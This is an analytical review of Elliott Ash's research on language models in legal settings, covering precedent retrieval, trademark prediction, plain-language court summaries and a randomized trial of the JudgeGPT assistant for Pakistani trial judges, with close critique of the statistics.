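# Elliott Ash's studies of large language models in legal and judicial decision-making

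## Ash's earlier research on judges and legal text

Elliott Ash is an economist and lawyer who studies courts, politics and the media by using computers to analyse large collections of text. He is Associate Professor of Law, Economics, and Data Science at ETH Zurich. According to RFBerlin's *About Elliott Ash*, he has a doctorate in economics and a law degree from Columbia University, and a master's degree in international criminal law from the University of Amsterdam. He is also a Scientific Lead for human-AI alignment in the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme run by ETH Zurich and EPFL. On his website, Ash describes himself as the founder and developer of Tracelaw.

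Much of Ash's recent legal work concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests by generating text. His largest study of them gave Pakistani trial judges an assistant called JudgeGPT. His interest in such tools predates the current models. EconPapers' *Details about Elliott Ash* lists his 2018 article on tools for a "driverless" legal system, but the systems he has tested since then mostly assist people, who still make the decisions.

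Ash has spent years measuring how judges decide cases without language models, which helps in assessing whether a model would improve a court's decisions. With eight coauthors, he examined more than 5 million Indian criminal case records from 2010 to 2018. Indian courts assign cases to judges in a way that is close to random, so the researchers could compare defendants whose judge shared their gender or religion with defendants whose judge did not. They found no overall effect of shared gender, religion or surname, which often indicates caste. They did find a small religious bias during Ramadan and a bias where judge and defendant had the same rare surname. In the United States, Ash and Michael Poyker used near-random differences in Fox News's channel position to study how viewership affected almost 7 million sentencing decisions. Higher viewership led to longer sentences, especially for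 Black defendants, and the effect appeared only among elected judges, not appointed ones. Ash, Arianna Ornaghi and Daniel L. Chen scored US appeals court judges by the gender stereotypes in their written opinions. Judges who used more stereotyped language voted more conservatively in gender-related cases and were more likely to reverse a lower-court judge if she was a woman. This is a correlation, and the language may not cause the rulings, because judges' language is not randomly assigned. Ash, Chen and Suresh Naidu found that US federal judges who had attended an intensive economics programme afterwards ruled against regulators more often and imposed harsher sentences.

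In 2024 Ash and various coauthors published three tests of language models on legal tasks that professionals had already done: a judge had chosen a quotation, an examiner had ruled on a trademark, and a lawyer had summarized a case. The summary experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4. The quotation and trademark experiments used smaller language models that label text but do not write it. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest.

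### Finding the passage a judge would cite

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must or should follow. US lawyers build their arguments from precedents and spend much of their time looking for the right ones. *LePaRD* (Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023), which Ash co-wrote with three others, turned that search into a test for models. When a federal judge quotes an older opinion, the words before the quotation usually make a legal point, and the judge picked the quoted passage to support it. The test treats that passage as the correct answer. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), for instance, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress must define the limits of what people can patent, and then quoted *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) on the duty of judges "to say what the law is." The model sees only the words before the quotation and has to pick out the *Marbury* sentence.

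To collect such examples, the researchers searched 1.7 million published federal opinions for quotations of more than five words and found 15.8 million. They compared each one with the opinions the judge had cited, allowing for scanning errors and small changes of wording. They found the source sentence for 4.3 million quotations, which came from 1.8 million different passages. A licensed attorney then read 100 random examples and found that in 99 of them the preceding text was enough to see why the passage was relevant.

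The main measure was recall, the share of correct items that a search returns. Each example here has one correct passage, so "recall at 10" is the share of examples in which that passage is among the model's ten best guesses. Suppose a model ranks passages for five legal arguments, and the passages the judges quoted rank 1st, 4th, 9th, 23rd and 310th. One of the five is at the top, so recall at 1 is 1/5, or 20%. Three are in the top ten, so recall at 10 is 3/5, or 60%. The best model in the paper had a recall at 10 of almost exactly 60% when it chose among the 10,000 most-cited passages.

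| Method | Recall at 1 (10,000 passages) | Recall at 10 (10,000 passages) | Recall at 10 (50,000 passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5.0% | 19.5% | 13.5% |
| SBERT, as released | 3.8% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| SBERT, trained on LePaRD | 9.0% | 44.8% | 25.9% |
| LEGAL-BERT classifier | 16.7% | 47.7% | 25.2% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 19.7% | 59.1% | 39.3% |

BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, much as a keyword search does. SBERT converts each text into a list of numbers and finds passages whose numbers are close to the query's. The two classifiers treat every passage as a separate label and learn which label goes with which kind of argument.

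BM25 did badly because judges often cite a sentence that shares few words with their own. For example, US courts use the phrase "play in the joints" for a certain kind of state action towards religion, but nothing in those words would lead a search engine to that subject. A model has to learn the link from examples of courts citing the phrase for that purpose. Training on LePaRD more than doubled SBERT's recall at 10. LEGAL-BERT did worse than the general-purpose DistilBERT despite its earlier training on legal documents. Mahari and colleagues suspect that text from other countries' legal systems hurt its performance.

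The 59% figure overstates how well the classifier would do on the full dataset, because it covers only the 10,000 most-cited passages. These are about 0.6% of all passages in the dataset and have the most examples to learn from. Judges had quoted 64% of all passages just once, and a classifier is unlikely to predict those correctly. It also needs retraining whenever courts produce new precedent. But the figure may understate how often the classifier picks a suitable passage, since several passages may support the same point equally well and the test counts every one except the judge's own choice as a miss.

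Mahari and colleagues thought that such a search could be used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and gives an LLM the passages it finds before the LLM answers. RAG is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources presented as fact. They had a recent example in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a lawyer relied on ChatGPT for a brief that cited nonexistent cases. With RAG, a lawyer can inspect the real cases first and discard irrelevant ones, though Mahari and colleagues expected this to reduce the risk of hallucination, not eliminate it.

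Other researchers have continued to work on the task. *GuRE* (2025) uses a generative model to rewrite the query before the search starts. It lists 1.92 million examples for the 10,000-passage version of LePaRD, where the original paper has about 520,000, so newer scores are not directly comparable with the original 59%. *CLERC* (2025) combines finding relevant US cases with writing legal analysis from them. *LegalPincite* (2026) supplies a similar passage-level dataset for the Court of Justice of the European Union, drawing on 110,601 pairs of citing and cited paragraphs and 890 relevance ratings by two legal experts. *When Machines Speak*, a paper on adding machine-made symbols to LLMs, still used LePaRD as a test in August 2026.

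A comparison table in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists LePaRD as having neither real user queries nor manually verified answers. The second criticism is a little harsh, given that the attorney checked 100 examples, but the first seems right. Queries in the public defenders' dataset average about nine words, while LePaRD's average more than 560 characters of finished judicial prose, which a lawyer just starting on a problem would not have written yet. The 59% also doesn't indicate what a current LLM could do, since DistilBERT was small even in 2023 and Mahari and colleagues expected larger models to beat it.

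### Predicting whether a trademark is distinctive

Trademark examiners decide hundreds of thousands of times a year whether a mark is inherently distinctive, meaning that consumers recognize it at once as the sign of a particular seller. US law places marks on a spectrum named after a 1976 appeals court decision, *Abercrombie & Fitch v. Hunting World*. Invented words such as Xerox are the most distinctive, followed by ordinary words with no link to the product, such as Apple for computers, and then words that hint at it, such as Ivory for soap. These three kinds of mark are inherently distinctive, but words that merely describe the product and generic names such as "escalator" are not. The owner of a descriptive mark can still register it by showing that the public has come to connect it with one seller, but that is often difficult and costly.

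Adarsh, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Abercrombie*, trained a model on 1 million trademark applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office from 2012 to 2017. The model took in the mark, the product description and the product's official class, and returned a probability that the mark was inherently distinctive for that product. An invented word can be recognized from the mark alone, but to determine that "Apple" is distinctive for computers and would not be for fruit, the model has to relate the mark to the product description. The researchers tested the model on 234,000 applications from 2018 and 264,000 from 2019, and its predictions matched the office's decisions about 86% of the time.

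That number should be compared with a baseline. If 80% of the marks were distinctive, for example, a program that always answered "distinctive" would be right 80% of the time. The paper's other overall score, an AUC of 0.77, does not have this weakness. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly drawn distinctive mark a higher probability of being distinctive than a randomly drawn non-distinctive one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the model did better than chance but was some way from reliable.

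The model was more accurate when its predicted probability was close to 0% or 100%, with more than 90% of those answers matching the office's. On this basis, Adarsh and colleagues describe a "robot trademark clerk", a support system that would give examiners, judges, lawyers and firms a prediction with a level of confidence. It could also show which features of the application drove the prediction, but the examiner would still decide. The office took 14.3 months on average to process an application in September 2024, and could use the confident predictions to get through easy files faster. For marks without a confident prediction, Adarsh and colleagues ask whether the Abercrombie spectrum is a good basis for granting protection at all.

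The model learned to predict what examiners do, which is not the same as what the law requires, and it will repeat whatever mistakes examiners make consistently. Adarsh and colleagues put part of the 14% error down to human disagreement over a subjective test. Judges may be no firmer a standard. Lu, in a 2025 law journal article, explores the possibility that US federal judges reason poorly about the distinctiveness of word marks. Pictures raise problems of their own, and Beebe, Fromer and Stein, in *Trademark Law's View of the Image*, call the law's approach to them primitive and incoherent. (Beebe and Fromer also worked on the Abercrombie paper.)

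General-purpose LLMs had done poorly at this task a year or two earlier. Adarsh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goodhue and Wei asked GPT-3.5 to classify 24 marks. It classified 13 correctly: 6 of the 15 on the main trademark register and 7 of the 9 on the secondary register, where descriptive marks go. On LegalBench, a collection of more than 160 legal tasks for language models, the best early result for the Abercrombie question was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, so their poor results are not evidence about the LLMs of 2026.

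### Summaries for readers without legal training

Ash's work on summaries is for the public, most of whom will never read a Supreme Court opinion all the way through. Bauer, Stammbach and colleagues made an earlier attempt in *Legal Extractive Summarization of U.S. Court Opinions*, using 430,000 opinions to develop models that pick out the key passages. Those passages keep the court's jargon. An LLM can explain an opinion in simpler words, but the rewording can introduce errors.

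In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to summarize Supreme Court cases in plain language. The model first condensed the facts of a case to a sentence or two and took the main arguments from the syllabus, the official summary that comes with the Court's opinion. It then rewrote the result for a 7th-grade reader (age 12 or 13) in no more than ten short paragraphs, with definitions of legal terms. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, the finished texts scored about 65, compared with about 40 for the syllabuses and about 30 for summaries by legal professionals on the website Justia.

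In July 2023, Ash and his coauthors recruited 120 people through the online survey service Prolific, half of them with a college degree. Each person read summaries of five Supreme Court decisions from a pool of 15, one each on affirmative action, abortion, labor, police searches and LGBT rights. For each case, participants were randomly assigned either the GPT-4 summary or the Justia one. The analysis covers 560 of these readings.

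People who read the GPT-4 version were 10.7 percentage points more likely to say correctly which way the court had ruled (about 80% compared with roughly 69%). The standard error is 3.5 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect between about 4 and 18 points. The question had two possible answers, so a guess would be right about half the time. If everyone who did not know the answer guessed, the share who knew it rose from about 38% to about 60%. On an easier question about the area of law, 96% were right and the choice of summary made no difference.

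Readers also preferred the GPT-4 summaries. They were 20 points more likely to find the level of detail right. Their ratings for clarity and for willingness to share the text with a friend were each 0.43 higher on the survey's response scales. These gains were larger among people without a college degree.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. GPT-4 was writing for a 7th-grader, while the Justia summaries suit university graduates, and a lawyer given the same instructions as GPT-4 might have done as well, though more slowly and at greater cost. GPT-4 also had instructions to persuade the reader that the court was right. Arguing for the winning side makes it easier for readers to tell which side won. It may also change what they think of the ruling, which Ash and colleagues were still investigating when they wrote the paper.

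Accuracy is the other worry. A legal professional read all the summaries and was satisfied with them, but the summary of *Gonzales v. Carhart*, an abortion case, ends with definitions of four terms that appear nowhere else in it. GPT-4 had taken the terms from the examples in its instructions, and it defined "penumbras", which in constitutional law are rights that the text implies, as the shadows people see during an eclipse. Ash and his co-authors also point to a trial summary of *Brown v. Board of Education* that leaves out the evidence on the psychological harm of segregation because the syllabus does not mention it. All 15 cases in the experiment were famous and mostly free of technical law, so the results may not apply to a tax or patent dispute.

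GPT-4 could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, so the authors worked from the syllabus instead of the full opinion. Current models can take in whole opinions. Plain-language summaries are also now used outside research. LawNext's *Free Legal Research Platform Descrybe.ai Rolls Out Major Upgrade* (2024) reports that Descrybe.ai used newer LLMs to rewrite the summaries of all its cases and added simplified versions in English and Spanish.

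## Building an AI assistant for judges and teaching them to use it

According to Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), the main paper on the JudgeGPT trial, Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. About 82% of these were in the trial courts, where judges hear witnesses and establish the facts. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. Half of the judges who answered the trial's surveys had at least 366 cases waiting. They spent an average of 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments and another 11 on administration, with little support for research or drafting. An LLM might shorten the research and writing, though it cannot hear witnesses for them.

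Ash built JudgeGPT with Sultan Mehmood, an economist at the New Economic School in Moscow, and Christoph Goessmann, then at ETH Zurich. They partnered with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with any LLM when the study began. Focus groups suggested that few would use the tool well if they only received an account, so the researchers also developed a course. They designed the trial to separate the effect of the course from that of the tool.

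### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT looks like an ordinary chatbot and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as Ash and his coauthors suggested in their paper on finding precedents. In one example, shown in a screenshot in Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a user asks for a list of robbery cases from the 2000s.

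JudgeGPT first chooses search terms from the judge's request. It looks for them in 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, which the researchers had already split into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighbouring passages overlap by 128 tokens so that a sentence at the edge of one passage keeps some of its context. BM25, the keyword method from the precedent study, ranks the passages, and JudgeGPT sends the top ten to the model along with the request.

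The model also receives a hidden instruction that the judge cannot edit. The instruction describes the model's job as helping a Pakistani judge with research, summaries, drafting, translation and administration, and includes the words "make sure to only cite cases given to you." The answer has footnotes, and the judge can click on one to open the source and read what the court wrote.

The opinions date from 1900 to 2024. About 85% come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges already used when drafting judgments, and the rest come from the Supreme Court and the High Courts of Lahore and Sindh. Trial judges must follow many of these decisions, or at least give them great weight, so the collection is close to what they would consult anyway.

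This design mainly guards against invented cases, the error that embarrassed the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*. The model receives real cases to work from, and a judge who looks for the source of an invented case will find that there isn't one. However, LLMs sometimes ignore their instructions.

Other errors can still get through:

- **The search can miss the right case.** BM25 did badly in the precedent study. JudgeGPT may do better because it composes its own search terms, but a keyword search will not connect "the 2000s" with a judgment from 2004 unless those terms include the year.
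- **The model can misread a real case.** A passage of 1,000 tokens may contain the losing side's argument, or a rule that a later court has rejected, and the model could present either as the law.
- **The model can make unsupported statements.** It also draws on what it learned in training, and the hidden instruction lets it rely on "current Pakistan law" as well as on the cases supplied.

Footnotes help only if the judge opens them. The trial's registration described the system as "protected against plagiarism, hallucination, and providing false citations". That claim is too strong, and in their own course the researchers taught judges to check every answer for hallucinations. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often JudgeGPT's answers were wrong.

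### Who received the tool, and when

The trial covered 1,559 judges, all of them volunteers and about half of all trial judges in Pakistan. The largest of its three arms had 1,197 judges, who received JudgeGPT and targeted training, a course on using it for particular judicial tasks. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and generic training, a course on technology and law that did not teach them to use the tool. The control group of 182 took the generic course and had no access to JudgeGPT. The first arm was much larger because demand for the tool was high and the Academy wanted more judges to have both the tool and the targeted training.

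| Wave | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 487 | Yes | Targeted | March–April 2024 |
| Second | 492 | Yes | Targeted | September–October 2024 |
| Third | 218 | Yes | Targeted | February–April 2025 |
| Third | 180 | Yes | Generic | February–April 2025 |
| Third | 182 | No | Generic | February–April 2025 |

The original plan was simpler. Economists often register an experiment before they run it, so that readers can see what changed later. The entry for this trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), dates from January 2024 and describes a study of about 800 judges. Half would take the course in early 2024, and the other half would serve as the control group while waiting about eight months to take it.

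By February the researchers had 980 volunteers, and they randomly assigned 488 to the first course and 492 to wait (later documents correct the total to 979 and the first group to 487). By April, another 205 judges had heard about the password-protected tool and asked to join. According to an update in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers pooled these 205 with the 492 who were waiting. On 26 April they randomly split the 697 judges into a group of 349, who would take the September course, and a new control group of 348. They did this rather than add the late applicants to the waiting group because people who apply after hearing about a tool may differ from those who signed up at the start.

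The researchers later abandoned this split as well. All 492 judges from the original waiting group took the course in September, and by October the number of late applicants had grown to 580. On 23 October the researchers randomly divided the 580 among the three arms in the final paper. The October update in the AEA RCT Registry includes no reason for dropping the April plan.

As a result, every judge with generic training had applied late, while 979 of the 1,197 judges with targeted training had applied early and could not have been assigned to either of the other arms. Early and late applicants supported AI about equally, but late applicants rated their own legal research skills lower, at about 6.2 out of 10 compared with 6.7. Only the 580 late applicants were randomly assigned among all three arms. A comparison limited to them is much smaller, and 71 of the 218 with targeted training never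 received an account because they had not completed a required survey.

The planned outcomes changed too. The primary outcomes in the original registration were course participation, use of the tool, the quality of judgments and judges' opinions of AI. The number of cases courts resolve was a secondary outcome, which the researchers planned to study if they could get the data. In November 2024 they removed this outcome from the summary of outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, but it later became the paper's best-known result.

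### What the course taught

Ash gave the lectures in all three arms. Each course had six lectures, quizzes, five home assignments and a final project. The lectures were on Zoom from 7:30 to 9 p.m. so that judges could attend after court. Judges who completed a course received a certificate from ETH Zurich and the Academy, and the most engaged 1% could win an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% of the judges submitted at least one assignment.

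The targeted course explained what an LLM is and gave examples of good and bad answers. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources. The course recommended improving texts and summarizing documents as valuable, low-risk uses. In both cases the judge supplies the text, so errors are fairly easy to spot. The course warned against asking open legal questions, meaning general ones not tied to a particular statute or precedent. Hallucination is more likely there, and a judge who doesn't know the answer has nothing at hand to check it against.

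The other two arms took a generic course on legal research websites, machine learning and bias in AI. It was meant to give them the same contact with the Academy and the same amount of teaching, so that any difference would come from JudgeGPT or from the instruction in using it. The researchers taught every arm something about the risks of AI because control judges could still use ChatGPT on their own. The October plan also added a hallucination warning to the tool for judges with access and generic training. The trial therefore compares detailed, practical instruction with a general introduction, and no group received the tool without any teaching.

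### How much the judges used it

On average, judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, while those with generic training logged in about 10 times and sent about 25 prompts. The control group had no accounts.

Part of this gap arises because the targeted course set homework that required AI, and the count includes those prompts. Most judges with targeted training also received their accounts months before anyone with generic training. Counting from the date of access is fairer, and the gap is still large. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had about three times as many logins and more than four times as many prompts as those with generic training.

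JudgeGPT's active users fell from 692 in March 2025, during the last round of courses, to 234 in May 2026, when 1,531 people had accounts. Monthly prompts fell from about 26,500 to 3,200 over the same period. Some judges may have lost interest, and others may have switched to newer chatbots, a switch that JudgeGPT's records would not show.

In the follow-up survey, which about 1,070 judges answered, 55% of the control group said they used GPT or other AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Such informal use predates the trial's results. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Integration in Pakistan's Criminal Justice System* (2026) mentions lower courts that used ChatGPT for legal research in 2023, in an injunction case and a juvenile bail case. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialized tool, and in most cases training in its use, with judges who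 often used some other AI system. JudgeGPT's effect could well be larger in a court with no AI at all.

Targeted training raised the share of frequent users by about 13 percentage points. Generic training with access raised it by about 5 points, which is not statistically significant. The gap between the two groups with access is not significant either, so this doesn't establish that the type of training made the difference. The 13-point increase also depends heavily on the first wave, where the difference from the control group was about 21 points. In the second and third waves it was only 7 or 8 points, and neither figure is significant. There is strong evidence that targeted training increased the use of JudgeGPT, but only fairly weak evidence that it made judges heavier users of AI in general.

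Attitudes changed less. On a scale from 1 to 4, judges in both access arms rated their support for using AI assistants in their work about 0.22 points higher than the control group did. Access seems to have been enough for this, since targeted training added nothing. The control group's average was already about 3.5, which left little room for improvement. Judges with targeted training were somewhat more likely to say that an AI course can make judges more productive. Familiarity with Microsoft Office, search engines and WhatsApp did not change in either arm, so the judges had not simply become more positive about technology in general.

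### What the judges asked for

JudgeGPT recorded every conversation. To sort them, Mehmood and colleagues had a language model label the task and the judge's apparent intention, using the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's replies. The table gives the average share of each task across 805 judges, with examples from the records.

| Task | Average share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open legal question | 40% | Whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit |
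| Improving a text | 17% | Correcting the grammar of a court document |
| Writing a new text | 15% | Rewriting an order in light of a 2023 judgment from Peshawar |
| Finding sources | 12% | Finding a judgment on property whose location is in dispute |
| Help with a decision | 8% | Saying how a dispute between two brothers over a business should end |
| Summarizing a document | 4% | Summarizing an order of the High Court of Sindh |
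| Other | 5% | Asking how to become Chief Justice |

Open questions were the most common task, more than twice as common as any other, even though the course had warned against them. Many were probably harmless, such as a request to explain a term that the judge half remembered, but wrong answers to open questions are the hardest to notice.

The labels for intention show how much of the thinking judges left to the model. Nearly 60% of prompts sought information about the law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help with a task such as simplifying a finished judgment for the people involved in the case. Another fifth were substantive delegation, in which the judge asked the model to assess the right decision or write its reasoning, giving it little beyond the facts. One judge, for example, asked whether the accused in a smuggling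 case was entitled to bail, given that an investigating officer had inserted his name.

A fifth is a lot for a tool that was meant to leave decisions to judges, and the Supreme Court of Pakistan has told judges to preserve human oversight when they use it. The records do not show how judges used the answers. A judge who asked about bail may have been testing a view already reached and then ignored the answer, or may have copied the answer into an order. Some labels could also be wrong. Mehmood and colleagues report checking their measure of writing quality against human readers, but they do not report doing so for the labels.

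Compared with generic training, targeted training increased the share of requests to improve or summarize a text and reduced the share of open legal questions. The course had recommended both changes, so the judges seem to have taken its advice. They also made more requests in which they had already decided the substance. Mehmood and colleagues do not mention a fall in substantive delegation.

These results are shares of prompts. Judges with targeted training sent about eight times as many prompts as judges with generic training, so they probably asked more open legal questions in total, even though such questions made up a smaller share of their prompts. They also handed more decisions and reasoning to the model, unless their share of substantive delegation fell very sharply.

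## Measuring the effect on cases, appeals, written judgments and bias

Judges could use JudgeGPT often and like it without deciding more cases, so Mehmood and colleagues also used court records. Pakistan's Law and Justice Commission publishes these by district and year, with no figures for individual judges, so the researchers compared districts rather than judges with and without the tool.

### How the district comparison works

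The records end in December 2024, before the third wave began. The researchers calculated the exposure of each of 118 districts by dividing its number of first-wave judges by the number of judges working there in 2023. The median exposure was about 20%. They then used difference-in-differences to test whether the number of resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts with higher exposure.

Suppose two districts each resolve 20,000 cases a year before the course. In 2024 one of them, with an exposure of 30%, resolves 24,000, and the other, with an exposure of 10%, resolves 22,000. The first district gained 2,000 more cases and had 0.20 more exposure, which works out at 10,000 cases per unit of exposure. The real calculation does this for all the districts at once:

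cases resolved = β × exposure × (1 in 2024, 0 in 2021–2023) + district effect + year effect + controls + error

The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, and the year effect removes changes that all districts share. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. β is the predicted number of extra cases a year if exposure rose from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every judge in the district took the first course.

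The estimate of β is 9,239, with a standard error of 600, and three versions with fewer controls give estimates from 8,282 to 9,371. For the median district, the effect is 0.20 × 9,239 = 1,848 more cases a year, a 6.3% increase on the 29,201 that the average district resolved. In an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, the MIT economist David Autor, who was not involved, calls the 6.3% credible but not overwhelming. Ash says in the same article that the figure comes from the first nine months of the trial, and that the team has since updated the model and the database.

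### How much more each judge would have to do

The 6.3% increase in resolved cases is an average over whole districts, where only about one in five judges were in the first wave. If the other judges resolved as many cases as before, the first-wave judges produced the entire increase, and each of them resolved about 6.3 ÷ 0.20 = 32% more. Mehmood and colleagues arrive at almost the same number in an appendix on costs, with 462 extra cases per judge a year, or 33%. Because the course began only around March, the gain in the remaining ten months would have to be closer to 40%.

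It is hard to believe that judges with targeted training handled a third more cases. In the follow-up survey, they reported about the same workload and hours of research and administration as the control group. The researchers conclude that the judges became more productive and did not just work longer. Using JudgeGPT could explain why each case took less research, but not how judges found the court time for the extra cases.

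The usage records are another reason to doubt the estimate. If each of the 487 first-wave judges resolved 462 extra cases in 2024, the total would be about 225,000. From March to December that year, JudgeGPT received only about 174,000 prompts from all its users, including homework and prompts from second-wave judges. One good prompt can help with several cases, for example by producing a template for routine orders, and some judges may have applied what they learned in the course to ChatGPT. Still, it would be odd for a research and drafting assistant to account for more extra cases than it received prompts.

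The figure per judge would be lower if trained judges also helped their colleagues. The researchers found no such spillovers, but they checked control judges' use of AI and opinions of it, not how many cases those judges resolved.

### Other explanations for the increase

Random assignment makes the comparison between judges much more reliable than the comparison between districts. For example, two districts might each have 20 judges, with 12 volunteering in one and 2 in the other. The lottery sends about half of the volunteers to the first course, so about 30% of all judges in one district attend it and 5% in the other. Nearly all of this gap comes from the number of volunteers, which is not random. Judges may be more likely to volunteer in districts where the courts are already modernizing, and those districts might have resolved more cases in 2024 even without the course.

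Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge in their appendices that they randomized judges, not districts. They reply mainly with a balance test, which found no significant relationship between exposure and earlier district characteristics such as caseload and number of judges. They also address the concern that exposure might reflect the size of a court. But none of their analyses controls for the share of judges who signed up. They already have the data to compare districts with similar sign-up rates, where differences in exposure would come mostly from the lottery.

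The second wave's 492 judges took the course in September and October, so the 2024 court records also include some of their work with JudgeGPT. Districts with many volunteers tended to have many judges in both waves, so the estimate for the first wave may include some of the second wave's effect on cases. If the two waves were equally large in every district and had the same monthly effect, with ten months of access for the first and four for the second, the 32% estimate would fall to about 23%.

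The results also cover only one year, and it was unusual. Pakistan's district courts resolved 3.30 million cases in 2023 and 4.96 million in 2024, an increase of 50%. Most of the rise was in ordinary criminal cases, which went from 1.76 million to 3.20 million, while civil cases rose only from 1.47 million to 1.70 million. Even 225,000 extra cases would account for only about a seventh of the total increase, and the paper does not explain the rest. In separate analyses of the two types, the estimated effect, converted into numbers of cases, was almost six times as large for criminal cases as for civil ones. So JudgeGPT's apparent effect is concentrated in criminal cases, where something else was already increasing the numbers. The year effect removes the influence of that other cause only if it added about the same number of cases everywhere, or at least was unrelated to exposure.

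The researchers ran several further checks:

- **Earlier years.** Before 2024, districts with high and low exposure had followed similar paths. This is reassuring, though three earlier years are not many when the national total had swung from 3.7 million to 1.8 million and back to 3.3 million.
- **Leaving out regions.** The estimate stayed positive when they dropped any one region.
- **Random reshuffling.** They reassigned treatment at random 1,000 times, and the real estimate was far outside the usual range of the results. They do not say whether the reshuffling kept the number of volunteers in each district fixed, which it would have to do to address the sign-up problem.
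- **A different measure of exposure.** They replaced the share of first-wave judges with the logarithm of their number. The estimate was again positive, but implausibly large. Doubling the number of first-wave judges, for example from four to eight, would add about 15,000 cases a year, half of what an average district resolves.

The paper's summary statistics also appear to contain an error. Exposure is a share of judges, so it cannot exceed 1, but the table lists a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The mistake may be only in that table. The researchers should clarify whether the main calculation used the same values, because a few extreme districts could then dominate the result.

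The researchers who measured the effect also built the tool, and one of them taught the course. They declare no competing financial interests, the case counts come from the government, and the judges did not know which outcomes the study would use. The researchers' involvement could still have influenced their choice of analysis. Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial before they had the court records, but their plan does not describe the district comparison, so an independent reanalysis would be valuable.

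JudgeGPT may well have helped judges resolve more cases, but the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate. The district comparison is much weaker evidence than one would expect from a randomized trial of 1,559 judges. Records for 2025 will not fully settle the question because nearly all the volunteers had the tool by then.

### Appeals and savings

Judges can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers also counted appeals within the district courts, where a different judge reviews the decision. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure, the rate fell by an estimated 0.17 appeals per 1,000 cases, or less than 1% of the average, so total appeals grew almost as fast as resolved cases.

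Even this small fall is uncertain. Its p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect, is 0.082. Testing many outcomes will produce some apparent effects by chance, and a standard correction for this raises the p-value to 0.464. The results show no sign of a large rise in appeals, which matters more than whether they fell slightly.

Appeal rates are a rough measure of quality. Someone who loses unfairly may not be able to afford an appeal, and if judges used the tool mainly to clear simple cases, the rate could fall with no improvement in their decisions. The rate at which higher courts overturn the judgments would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it to take several years to find out. In the article reposted by Telkom University, John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, accepts that the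 courts dealt with more cases more quickly but says it is less clear whether the quality of justice improved.

The paper also estimates that JudgeGPT saves the courts a net $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. The calculation starts with ten judges who each resolve 115 cases a month, or 1,150 in total. With JudgeGPT, each would resolve 153.5, so eight judges could do the same work. Employing two fewer judges, at $12,323 a year each, saves $24,646. The tool costs $6.50 per judge per month, or $624 a year for eight judges, so the courts save a net $24,022, or 38.5 times the cost. At $20 per judge per month, the ratio falls to 11.8.

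No court has cut positions, and with such a large backlog, Pakistan would presumably prefer to keep its judges and clear cases faster. The researchers describe the figure as the salary value of the extra capacity. The estimate depends on the doubtful 33% gain and leaves out the labour needed to develop the tool, maintain it and support its users. But JudgeGPT's running costs are only $78 per judge per year, about 0.6% of a salary, so even a 1% increase in output would cover them.

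### The quality of written judgments

Pakistan does not systematically digitize its trial-court judgments, so the researchers used about 4,000 that judges had submitted through the courses. In their registered plan, Mehmood and colleagues had instead expected the Academy to supply a random sample of 50 judgments from before and after the training. Judges who choose what to submit may send their best work, and a course on writing with AI could change what they consider their best. The main comparisons cover only 259 judges, and the comparison for AI-written text covers only 191.

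The table shows how judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training differed from the control group. The p-values test both groups with access together.

| Measure | Control average | Estimated difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classified as AI-written | 15% | +8.5 points | 4.2 points | 0.16 |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 | 221 | 0.73 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | 3.1 | 0.037 |
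| Reading difficulty (standardized) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Later judgment preferred to earlier one | 42% | +17 points | 9 points | 0.194 |

A detection program from Pangram Labs estimated how much of each text was written by AI. The increase is what one would expect if judges drafted with JudgeGPT, though the joint test does not confirm it. The control group's 15% suggests that some judges in that group also drafted with AI.

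Mehmood and colleagues measured quality by having OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compare two judgments by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after it, and pick the better one on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. The model picked the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Without ties, a judge whose writing had not changed would score about 50%. So roughly half of the 17-point gap may come from control judges whose later judgments were rated worse, and there is no obvious reason why a general course on technology would make judges write worse. The p-value is 0.194, so the whole difference could be due to chance.

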